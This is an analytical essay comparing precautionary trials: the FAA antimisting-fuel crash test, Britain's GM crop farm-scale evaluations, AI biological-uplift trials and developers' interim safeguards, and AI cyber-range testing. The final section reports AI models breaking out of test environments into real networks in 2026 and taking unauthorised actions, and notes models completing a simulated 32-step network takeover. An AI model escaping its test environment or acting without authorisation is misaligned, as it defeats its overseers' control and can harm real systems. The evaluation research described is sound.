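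The FAA went back to its wing rig to find out what had happened. Engineers mounted a small jet engine under the wing at 38° to the airflow and released fuel at 300 to 400 gallons a second. Some of the fuel entered the engine and caused a surge, which lit the spray, and a steady fire then burned in the sheltered area behind the engine. The fuel ignited for a different reason than in the crash, but the fire kept burning in much the same way. The agency could have run this test before crashing the Boeing if anyone had thought of the arrangement.

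When the engineers turned the engine to face the airflow, as in the original plan, the exhaust sheared the treated fuel into an extremely fine mist. Neither the heat of the exhaust nor a spark ignited the mist, but a small open flame did. The plan for the Boeing had included both running engines and an open flame at the tail, so even a crash that went as planned might have produced a fire. The FAA expected that such a fire would "in all probability" stay behind the aircraft, which may be right but looks too confident.

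There was also no second crash with ordinary kerosene for comparison, so the engineers could not test their belief that ordinary fuel would have caused a much worse fire. The light damage to the outside of the fuselage fits that belief.

The FAA held that the fuel works in 36 of 45 cases, or 80 per cent. Suppose a sceptic thinks it works in only 40 per cent. A single failure is then three times as likely on the sceptic's view as on the FAA's (60 per cent against 20), so somebody who had favoured the FAA's figure by nine to one should still favour it by three to one afterwards. A success would only have doubled the odds in the FAA's favour. This calculation treats the test as a random draw from real accidents, which it was not, but a result that nobody can repeat is a weak basis for either adopting a fuel or abandoning it.

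### Fifteen billion dollars

The fuel might not have become compulsory even if the crash test had succeeded. A study for the FAA estimated that converting the world's airliners would cost $15.5 billion over 20 years if the additive cost 6.9 cents per gallon of fuel, or $4.5 billion if it cost 1 cent. At the higher cost, ticket prices would have risen by 2 to 3 per cent.

These totals come to about $5.7 million or $1.7 million per life at 135 deaths a year, assuming the fuel saved everybody and future costs are not discounted. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had forecast 5,000 deaths between 1976 and 1990, a much higher rate that would cut the cost per life by about 60 per cent. The FAA's own studies found the benefits low compared with the costs. The crash test could not settle how many people such fires would kill or how much passengers should pay to prevent those deaths.

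The fuel also had practical problems. *Compatibility study of antimisting kerosene and the DC-10/KC fuel system* found in tests in 1981 and 1982 that it was incompatible with some of the aircraft's systems, though the problems did not look insurmountable. Too much water in the fuel produced a sticky white deposit, and in early flight tests gel had formed on filters for reasons the engineers never fully explained. Airlines would have needed long service trials before relying on the fuel.

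Donald Engen, who headed the FAA, wrote to Congressman Norman Mineta that the concept was "not practical for day-to-day airline operation in the foreseeable future". Blake's objection was instead about protection from fire. The crash stopped the move towards a rule, but a second, successful crash test would have answered only Blake's objection.

### Seats and escape lighting

The Boeing also carried experiments that depended less on a straight approach. DVIDS's *Controlled Impact Demonstration instrumented test dummies installed in plane* reports that NASA had fitted dummies and much of the airframe with instruments to measure the crash forces. Researchers got the impact data they wanted. *Controlled Impact Demonstration Review* reports that all but one row of seats stayed in place, every emergency exit still worked, and fire-blocking layers in the seats gave significant protection. Putting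 several experiments on one aircraft was a sensible precaution because nobody could repeat the crash.

The FAA issued two of the period's three main cabin safety rules in October 1984, weeks before the crash. They covered fire-resistant seat cushions and floor markings to guide passengers through smoke. The third, on extinguishers and smoke detectors, followed in March 1985. Mineta, who chaired the House aviation subcommittee, traced the rules to pressure from Congress. Members had introduced a bill with fixed deadlines, and Engen had agreed to a timetable to avoid it. For the seat cushions, the crash therefore served as a check on an existing rule.

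Mineta told the fuel researchers in October 1985 that the agency was still debating flammability standards for other cabin materials, although newer aircraft already used better materials than most of the fleet. He warned them not to hold up a workable improvement while they looked for a perfect one.

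## Genetically modified crops in Britain: farm-scale trials before approval

In Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations of genetically modified (GM) crops, farmers split each of 266 fields, growing a GM crop on one half and a conventional crop on the other. This gave the trials the comparison that the FAA's test lacked, since the FAA crashed one aircraft and did not crash a second with ordinary fuel. The trials cost about £6 million (Giles, 2005, *Transgenic crops take another knock*), or roughly £23,000 a field. In 2004 ministers used the results to reject two GM crops and accept a third, but nobody then grew the accepted crop.

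### A dispute about weeds

In the late 1990s seed companies wanted to sell beet, maize and oilseed rape that could survive glyphosate or glufosinate, herbicides that kill most plants. Farmers can wait until such a crop is well grown, then spray the whole field to kill large weeds that other herbicides miss.

Those weeds feed insects, and their seeds feed birds. Both insects and birds were already declining on British farmland, and English Nature (the government's wildlife adviser), the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds and some ecologists feared that the new crops would worsen the decline. Squire, who helped to run the trials and defends them firmly, explains in *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops* that farmers grow crops such as rape as a break between cereals, and that these breaks were probably the last general chance for broad-leaved weeds to set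 seed.

Supporters replied that farmers could compensate elsewhere, or farm less intensively at other points in the rotation. In *A novel approach to the use of genetically modified herbicide tolerant crops*, Dewar, May and colleagues (2003) developed a way of managing GM beet that was meant to benefit wildlife. Many opponents had other objections, such as the spread of genes to other plants, the contamination of organic food and the power of large biotechnology companies. The dispute therefore involved missing data, rival predictions and different values.

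English Nature took its concerns to the government, which decided in 1998 to hold trials on working farms. Commercial growing would wait until the trials had finished, as Firbank and Forcella (2000) noted in *Science*. This set an interim limit of zero on commercial growing, but only through a voluntary agreement between government and industry. According to the environmental news site edie, the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee wanted to halt the trials until a formal protocol specified, among other things, how much information would be enough to lift the moratorium. The request was reasonable because a trial can measure a loss of weeds precisely without showing how large a loss should keep a crop from being grown commercially.

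### From plots to farms

European law already required a form of staged testing. The preamble to Directive 2001/18/EC, which governs the release of GM organisms, sets out a "step by step" principle. Developers should reduce containment and increase the scale of release gradually, and take each new step only if their evaluation of the earlier ones shows that people and the environment will be protected. The trials began before this directive was adopted, but the 1990 directive it replaced contained the same principle.

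Experiments on small plots in Britain and abroad had suggested that the herbicide-tolerance trait itself had little or no ecological effect. Any harm was more likely to come from the way farmers sprayed the crop, which is hard to study on a small plot. Les Firbank, who coordinated the farm-scale trials, told Science News that the trials arose from concern that earlier studies had been too small (*Bioengineered crops have mixed eco effects*).

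The maize trials added a step that the law did not require. The environment minister, Elliot Morley, reminded MPs in May 2004 that the maize had always had approval and that only the voluntary moratorium had held it back (Hansard). Britain was therefore testing the hazards of a crop that the European assessment had not kept off the market.

In 1999, the research team reviewed old data, collected new data and concluded that it needed 60 to 75 sites per crop. Farmers then grew the spring-sown crops for the trials in 2000, 2001 and 2002.

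### Two halves of a field

The researchers chose farms and fields to represent the range of British farming conditions, from intensive to less intensive. They split each field and assigned the GM crop to one half at random. Perry, Rothery and colleagues (2003), in *Design, analysis and statistical power of the Farm-Scale Evaluations of genetically modified*, explain that half-fields reduced variability and made sampling more efficient. Two halves of one field have much the same soil, weather and history, which separate farms may not. A half-field was also big enough for farmers to manage much as they would a commercial crop. Farmers treated the conventional half in their usual way and the GM half as the manufacturer recommended.

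*Automated Discovery of Food Webs from Ecological Data Using Logic-Based Machine Learning*, a later study that used the data, describes 12 lines in each half-field, each running 32 m in from the edge, with fixed sampling points along them. Researchers collected small invertebrates with a suction sampler, running it for ten seconds, five times at each of two distances along three of the lines. Other teams counted bees, butterflies, and the beetles and spiders on the ground. Researchers also recorded weed seeds in the soil, growing weeds and their weight, and the seeds that fell from them.

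Farmers knew which half of each field grew the genetically modified crop, so they could have sprayed one half too lightly and distorted the comparison. The independent steering committee therefore wanted evidence that weed control was adequate on both halves. It rejected yield as a measure because the two halves grew different varieties, and relied instead on detailed records of how the crops developed. Some critics still thought the team should have measured yield.

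Three public research organisations ran the trials: the Centre for Ecology and Hydrology, Rothamsted Research and the Scottish Crop Research Institute. The steering committee examined the design of the trials and reviewed the papers before a scientific journal sent them to referees. Squire writes that neither civil servants nor the heads of the three organisations knew the results in advance. This was stricter than the arrangement at Thorney Island, where sponsors had the data before the public.

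Protesters damaged some of the sites, and some farmers suffered personal attacks. Squire says the damage did not come close to leaving too few fields for the analysis. Because oilseed rape seed survives in soil for years, the team advised in 2003 that a new rape crop in a former trial field might contain too many GM plants. At the government's request, farmers did not sow rape in those fields that year.

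### Why sixty fields

Researchers chose the number of fields using a power calculation, which estimates how likely an experiment is to detect an effect of a given size. In each field, the analysts compared the count on the GM half with the count on the conventional half, using logarithms so that a doubling and a halving were treated as equally large.

Suppose the true ratio between the halves is *R*, and the logarithm of the measured ratio varies between fields with a standard deviation of *s*. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of fields must be roughly

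*n* = 7.85 × *s*² / (ln *R*)²

If *s* is 1.12, a single field can easily show a threefold difference by chance. Detecting a true 1.5-fold difference then takes about 60 fields. With 40 fields, the chance of detecting it drops to about 63 per cent. As with Weinberg's mice, the sample needed grows quickly as effects get smaller or counts get noisier.

Perry and colleagues compared the trials with 82 earlier field experiments in ecology and found that none had even a third as many repetitions. *GM trials come a cropper* (Thomas, 2003) reported that environmentalists were still worried, before the results came out, that the analysis would miss ecologically important effects.

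*Farm-Scale Evaluations of spring-sown genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops* (Clark, Rothery and Perry, 2006) found that only 40 per cent of the 531 published analyses had more than an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1.5-fold effect. With a third fewer fields, about half as many would have reached that standard. The three statisticians, who had helped to design the trials, considered their original calculation vindicated. That seems fair for common weeds, but a finding of "no significant difference" could hide a substantial loss of a scarce insect.

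### What the fields showed

The *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society* published the results for the spring-sown crops in October 2003. The results for winter oilseed rape, sown in autumn, followed in March 2005.

| Crop | Fields | Weeds on the GM half, compared with the conventional half | Insects on the GM half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beet | 66 | between a third and a sixth of the weight and fallen seed | fewer bees and butterflies |
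| Spring oilseed rape | 67 | between a third and a sixth of the weight and fallen seed | fewer butterflies |
| Maize | 68 | 82% more weight late in the season, 87% more fallen seed | more insects |
| Winter oilseed rape | 65 | broad-leaved weeds: a third of the weight and fallen seed; grass weeds: three times the weight | up to two-thirds fewer butterflies, half as many bees |

The weed figures for the spring crops come from Heard, Hawes and colleagues (2003), *Weeds in fields with contrasting conventional and genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops*. The effects in beet and rape were much larger than the 1.5-fold difference used to plan the trials, so there were more than enough fields to detect them.

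The timing of spraying explains most of the pattern. On the conventional halves, farmers sprayed mainly around sowing and killed the first weeds to emerge, but later weeds survived beneath the crop and dropped seed. On the GM halves, more weeds came up at first, but farmers sprayed later and killed most of them. In maize, the conventional herbicides were so effective that more weeds survived under the GM system.

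In winter rape, the total number of weeds differed little between the halves, because extra grasses made up for the missing broad-leaved plants. But the grasses could not replace the flowers that bees and butterflies depend on. A cheaper trial that counted only total weeds might have found no problem.

After GM beet and spring rape, the soil held about 20 per cent fewer weed seeds than after the conventional crops. Firbank (2006), in *Effects of genetically modified*, reported that the difference for beet had become much smaller by the second year, for unclear reasons. The trials tested one GM crop in a field, so they could not show what would happen if farmers grew such crops in every rotation for 20 years. They also could not directly measure the effect on bird populations, because birds can fly from one half of a field to the other. Researchers later estimated the change in birds' food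 from the weed seeds and what was known of the birds' diets.

### The banned weedkiller

The good result for maize had an obvious weakness, because farmers had used atrazine on about three-quarters of the conventional halves. Atrazine was a very effective weedkiller that the European Union was about to phase out, so the trials had compared GM maize with normal practice that would soon be illegal. The Environmental Audit Committee called the comparison "unsatisfactory and invalid" and wanted no commercial planting until scientists had tested the maize again, according to BioCentury's *U.K. releases anti-GMO report* (2004).

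A team led by the Rothamsted statistician Joe Perry had meanwhile reanalysed the trial data. It found more weeds where farmers had not used atrazine, but still fewer than it would expect with GM maize. The team concluded that banning atrazine would reduce the benefit of GM maize but not eliminate it. The Independent reported that the advantage shrank by about a third.

The weakness of this answer was that only four of the conventional halves in the analysis had received no triazines, the group of herbicides that includes atrazine. With the variability assumed above, four fields would reliably reveal only differences of about fivefold or more. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, told MPs that the analysis covered about 26 fields under various kinds of management, which was true but did not solve this problem. She also wrongly described its authors as independent scientists who had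 not conducted the trials (Hansard (2004)), when Perry had led the work on the trials' design. Morley later told Parliament that the authors' own institutes had paid for the reanalysis and that scientists outside the trials had reviewed it.

The Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment (ACRE), the government's statutory adviser on GM crops, was more cautious than Perry in its *Response to the report of the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee* (2004). It thought that the herbicides that replaced atrazine might leave about as many weeds as the GM system did, and accepted that it needed more information. If they did, GM maize would be no better for wildlife than conventional maize, but it could still be approved because the government had asked whether the crop would cause harm. A repeat trial would have given a firmer answer, but a short approval with monitoring was defensible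 because maize has no wild relatives in Britain and its seed does not survive the winter there.

### From a count of weeds to a decision

On 13 January 2004, after two open meetings, ACRE advised that GM beet and spring rape would harm wildlife if farmers managed them as in the trials. It found no evidence that GM maize would cause such harm if farmers managed it similarly.

Beckett followed this advice on 9 March. Britain would oppose the growing of the beet and rape anywhere in the European Union under the management used in the trials. It would accept the maize in principle, on two conditions:

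- farmers had to manage it as in the trials, or in some other way that did not harm the environment
- the companies holding the consent had to study how herbicide use on conventional maize was changing, and submit new evidence if they wanted to renew the consent after October 2006

ACRE's advice treated a loss of weeds as harm, a judgement that counting weeds could not settle. Farmers pay for herbicides because they want fewer weeds, so the loss is harmful only to somebody who values the wildlife that depends on them. ACRE also compared each GM crop only with the conventional version of the same crop. Yet *Responses of plants and invertebrate trophic groups to contrasting herbicide regimes* (2003) reported that the numbers of some groups of invertebrates differed up to tenfold between crop species, much more than between GM and conventional management. A farmer who switched from one conventional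 crop to another could therefore affect wildlife more than one who adopted GM beet, and needed no permission. Beckett acknowledged to MPs that the best and worst crops for wildlife in the trials were both conventional, but said the government had far less control over how farmers grew conventional crops.

The rejection of beet and rape applied only to the spraying regime used in the trials. It left open whether another regime, perhaps one like Dewar's, would be acceptable.

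### Approved but never grown

Bayer withdrew its maize within weeks. The company said the government's conditions were too restrictive, according to *GM ban gives time to reflect* (Mail & Guardian, 2004), an opinion piece hostile to the crop.

Bayer had other reasons to hesitate. The maize still needed approval under pesticide law and a place on the national seed list, which required the agreement of the Scottish and Welsh administrations. Campaigners expected both administrations to be reluctant, as FoodNavigator's *UK agrees to GM crop, in principle* (2004) reported. Beckett wanted the GM industry to fund any compensation for other farmers whose crops were contaminated. She did not expect any planting before spring 2005, and the European consent would expire in October 2006, so Bayer could have counted on two seasons of sales at most. She also accepted that there was little, if any, demand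 for GM produce.

In 2026 British law still requires a separate assessment and consent for each GM crop, although England has exempted gene-edited plants whose changes could also have come from traditional breeding.

### What sixty fields could not answer

The trials largely settled the original question about beet and spring rape. Companies could plausibly argue beforehand that later spraying might help wildlife, but the results made this very hard to claim for the regimes they had recommended. ACRE thought the results were so consistent between years and places that future trials could be smaller. Perry and colleagues also wanted cheaper designs, but warned against using too few fields to save money.

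Much of the opposition to GM crops concerned matters outside the trials. During the trials, the government also sponsored a national debate, which found general unease about GM food and little support for growing the crops soon. John Whittingdale, speaking for the Conservative opposition, said that 90 per cent of the public had opposed commercial growing in that debate. People who join such debates are not a random sample, and Beckett cited an independent evaluation suggesting that hostility was less widespread than the organisers had reported. Still, nobody doubted that many people objected. Some wanted to protect organic farms, and others saw risks for farmers and wildlife from a product that offered shoppers nothing. Morley told MPs that some people would never accept GM food, whatever the evidence. That was probably true of some campaigners, but it was a poor answer to people who saw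 no benefit, since the government's own economic study had found the benefits to British farmers small and limited.

The results improved the researchers' reputation. Environmental groups had accused them of bias towards the biotechnology industry, and the findings on beet and rape made that accusation hard to maintain. Squire suspected that people would have praised the team's competence less if GM crops had proved good for wildlife, although the work would have been the same.

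## AI help with biological weapons: safeguards triggered before trials could settle the risk

Britain kept GM crops out of commercial fields until the farm-scale trials had finished. Two AI developers, however, released new models before any large laboratory trial had produced results on whether AI helps people make biological weapons. Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025 added extra safeguards to prevent such help, though both admitted they had no proof that the models required them. The first results from such a trial came out in February 2026.

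Experts disagree about how much these models help someone build a biological weapon, compared with search engines, textbooks and videos, though hardly anyone disputes that the models know a great deal of biology. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill gained by working in a laboratory. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, considers the net effect of models such as Anthropic's Claude on today's risk "relatively limited", according to Enikos's Greek account of a *New York Times* analysis. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers weak protection. They write for the biosecurity group SecureBio and base this opinion on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience rather than on measurement.

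### From question sets to laboratories

The easiest evidence to collect is a model's score on a fixed list of questions, which testers compare with the scores of human experts. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. A low score is reassuring, because a model that knows less than the experts is unlikely to replace one. A high score is harder to interpret, because experts write the questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

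Specialists can also question a model at length to see what information it will give. In April 2026 biosecurity experts warned that it was worryingly easy to get chatbots to explain how to make pathogens more dangerous, Enikos reports. Experts can judge whether an answer is correct and whether it matters, but they already know what to ask, and the exercise has no comparison group looking for the same information without the model.

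A controlled trial adds that comparison by randomly assigning people to use either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model, then giving both groups the same work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), participants worked entirely on computers. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience took on longer tasks. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without. This shows that novices can get correct answers from a model, which testing the model alone on a question set cannot establish, but the trial didn't test their laboratory skills.

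Trials of written plans come a little closer. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols. In one study described in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, compared with a group using the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported the institute's finding as "almost five times more likely", but odds are not the same as likelihood. If 10 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean 34 per cent in the AI group, or 3.4 times the rate. If half had succeeded, it would mean 82 per cent, or 1.6 times the rate.

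According to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), a 2024 Anthropic experiment with basic laboratory procedures found no evidence that Claude improved people's performance. In a later Anthropic trial, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Those with Claude 4 models, particularly Claude Opus 4, scored higher and made fewer of the errors that expert graders considered important. The models had improved between the trials, but the task had also shifted toward writing, which chatbots do well.

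### Eight weeks at the bench

Few earlier published studies examined hands-on laboratory work, and most of those were very small or short. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that recruited 153 people. Active Site, a non-profit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

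All participants had four hours of training in how to use AI models. Researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

Participants worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Three tasks formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a kind that laboratories use as a research tool. Together they stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave participants a stocked laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

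The team registered its main measure before the trial and its analysis plan before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group. Participants submitted their samples under code names so that assessors could not favour either group. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include developers of the models tested. It had a seat on the advisory board, which authorised publication, but no authority over the design. As at Thorney Island, a sponsor had an interest in the result, but setting the analysis plan in advance left it little room to influence that result.

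Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence. Most experts had expected more people to complete it. Parry, Williams and colleagues had collected predictions from 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

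| Share completing the core sequence | Internet only (%) | AI model and internet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trial team's planning assumption | 18.8 | 40.4 |
| Virologists (median) | 30 | 40 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8 | 16 |
| All forecasters (median) | 12 | 27 |
| Result | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The virologists knew the most about the work but did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. There were only 17 of them, so that ranking is not very reliable.

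On smaller measures, the AI group did somewhat better. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, and the difference was significant. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because excluding people who dropped out partly undoes the random assignment. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

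The team pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62, a large help. Under this model, the probability of at least some benefit is about 85 per cent. The team added this analysis because few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure registered in advance.

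Participants in the AI group did not use the models to their full potential. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 per cent never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and in the cell-growing task the heaviest users of AI did no better than the rest. The trial therefore measured the help that ordinary beginners get after a short course, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating its result as a worst case.

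### Why 153 people were too few

With nine successes in total, the trial had little chance of detecting a modest uplift. Suppose 5 per cent of novices succeed with the internet alone and 10 per cent with an AI model, so that the model doubles the number of people who can do the work. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs roughly

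*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The sum in square brackets is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375, and the square of the difference is 0.0025. That gives about 430 people per group, or 860 altogether, more than five times as many as took part. With 76 per group, the chance of detecting the doubling is only about 22 per cent. Hong and colleagues estimated a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Their figure is probably higher because they started from the observed 6.6 per cent and tested for a difference in only one direction.

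The team had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given the trial a 90 per cent chance of a clear result. But the tasks were much harder for beginners than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested.

The finding of "no significant difference" rules out a large uplift but not a smaller one. If the true success rate with AI had been 27 per cent, as the median forecaster expected, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million, so the trial rules out that forecast. If the true rate had been 10 per cent, the chance would have been about one in nine, which is too high to exclude that rate. Hong and colleagues' interval for the core sequence runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

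The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to a METR post by one of the organisers. At the same cost per person, a trial with 860 participants would cost just under $11 million, about half of Sandia's estimate for 20 releases of liquefied gas. The real figure would probably be lower, since most of the costs are fixed. METR considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Funding does seem to be available. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that a new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet a later trial in a different field, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, had only 157 participants.

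### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, and found that much of the trouble began at the computer rather than at the lab bench. This complicates the view, held by some people, that the low success rates proved tacit knowledge was the real barrier.

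They looked at the DNA task, which begins with choosing materials and a method, a step that a person can do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Of these, 12 (21 per cent) completed the task, which suggests that most people failed in the lab. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, just 29 people made a last attempt that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded.

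Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, attribute part of the weak result to mistakes by the models. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and think future trials could find more uplift. The 41 per cent may overstate how well the average novice would do, because people who chose correctly despite poor advice were perhaps also more capable in the laboratory.

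Nobody appears to have tested this by running a second laboratory trial with 2026 models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a smaller exercise, in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with either Beam, its own new model, or Kimi K3, a rival. The grading covered 14 features that a workable plan should have, but nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection wrote that, because the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, it could only conclude that neither model gives novices material uplift. A small, noisy sample is instead a reason to leave the question open, unless all the plans were so poor that the comparison hardly mattered. Reflection says its own laboratory trials, for more capable models, are at an early stage.

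### Safeguards without proof

Anthropic's policy requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, or when the company has not yet established that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards it first applied to Claude Opus 4. Automatic classifiers check users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow class of dangerous information, while more than 100 security controls protect the model against theft. Anthropic said that it had not determined whether Opus 4 required these safeguards, and that it might remove or adjust them if later tests put the model below the threshold. They are in effect an interim limit that the company set for itself.

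OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI rates a model's capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do so but treated it as High as a precaution. The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging some for expert review, according to Fortune (2025). In August OpenAI did the same with GPT-5, treating it as High as a precaution.

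Hong and colleagues' trial included Claude Opus 4 from the first day and GPT-5 for roughly the last two weeks, so it tested two of the models that had set off these precautions. It found no large effect, but Anthropic was still blocking suspicious biological work in September 2026. By the time the results came out, both developers had newer models, and the trial provided little evidence about them.

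It is also unclear what result would have been enough to lift the safeguards. In its definition, OpenAI does not specify how much help is "meaningful", and Hong and colleagues note that specialists have no consensus on this. A 1.4-fold gain per task might or might not count. British MPs had made a similar complaint about the GM crop trials when they asked how much evidence would end the moratorium.

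Anthropic has since separated help with known weapons from help with novel ones in its 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. The distinction makes sense because following a known method and inventing a new one require different abilities. It also shifts attention from novices to experts, and a laboratory trial with students cannot show how much a model helps a trained team. METR thinks trials with experts are feasible but much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

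### The case for acting first

Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, conceded that the company could not be sure ChatGPT Agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm. He still thought releasing it without the safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's decision as a model for other developers.

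The argument for the safeguards rests on the size of the possible harm. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters for the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or cost at least $1 trillion. The median answer was 0.3 per cent before the trial's results and 0.2 per cent after them. If a future trial found a success rate of 25 per cent with AI against 5 per cent without, the median would rise to 0.7 per cent. If an outbreak cost $1 trillion, the rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent would add $4 billion to the expected damage for a single year. These estimates are guesses by people who had just misjudged a much simpler question, and they include accidents as well as attacks. Even so, only very expensive safeguards would cost more than that.

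Trials are also slow. Companies usually release a model a few days to a few weeks after training ends, and METR counted four new leading models released during its trial. Safeguards take months to develop too, so a company that waits for a bad result won't have them ready when the result arrives. Anthropic said it acted early partly so that it could test and refine its protections before it needed them.

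METR proposes running a large trial about every six months and tightening safeguards if the results are bad. This works for a model that stays on the developer's own computers, but not for one that anybody can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

### The case against

Safeguards can hinder legitimate research. Anthropic acknowledged that its classifiers might sometimes block harmless questions, and METR expects such errors to matter more as models become more useful to scientists. Neither gives an error rate, so the harm to research, like the harm the safeguards are meant to prevent, is poorly measured.

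The forecasts also weaken the case for precaution. The people whose concern justified early action expected AI to help novices far more than it did. Among the forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk and nine raised it. A regulator who had written a permanent rule in mid-2025 from expert opinion would have relied on a predicted success rate five times too high. This is a good argument against permanent limits set without measurements, but a weaker one against safeguards that a company can adjust as evidence comes in.

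Outright opponents are harder to name. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists consider existing measures sufficient. Endy's view that today's chatbots add little risk is consistent with theirs, although he thinks this could change with models built specifically for biological research.

Some precautions do not depend on how much AI helps. A person who gets a perfect plan from a chatbot still has to obtain physical materials, and firms that make DNA to order can check what their customers ask for. In June 2026 scientists and AI executives signed an open letter calling for stricter controls on synthetic DNA, according to Enikos. CSIS wants the American government to widen its 2023 screening framework to cover public and private laboratories. The government was due to update that framework by August 2025 but had not finished a year later.

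## AI cyber attack and unsanctioned action: repeated runs and tests that escaped

In the biology trial, each participant needed eight weeks in a laboratory. An AI model can attack a simulated computer network in hours without a human operator, so testers can repeat the attempt until they know how often it succeeds. But a model that can break into a simulated network may also break into a real one if it can reach one from the test environment, as happened several times in 2026.

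Testers of such models measure both capability, which is what a model can do when asked, and propensity, which is what it tends to do unasked. They measure capability by giving the model a goal and counting how often it succeeds, and propensity by giving it a task and counting how often it does something that nobody authorised.

### A 32-step attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked AI models' cyber capabilities since 2023. It first asked models questions, then set them capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a system and retrieve hidden data. It later built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

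In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, in three of ten. The earlier version had failed on Cooling Tower, but AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network.

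These networks were easy targets because the models started with access to them, no security staff were watching, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI therefore would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. But the scores may also be too low, because AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and the model was still improving when it reached the cap.

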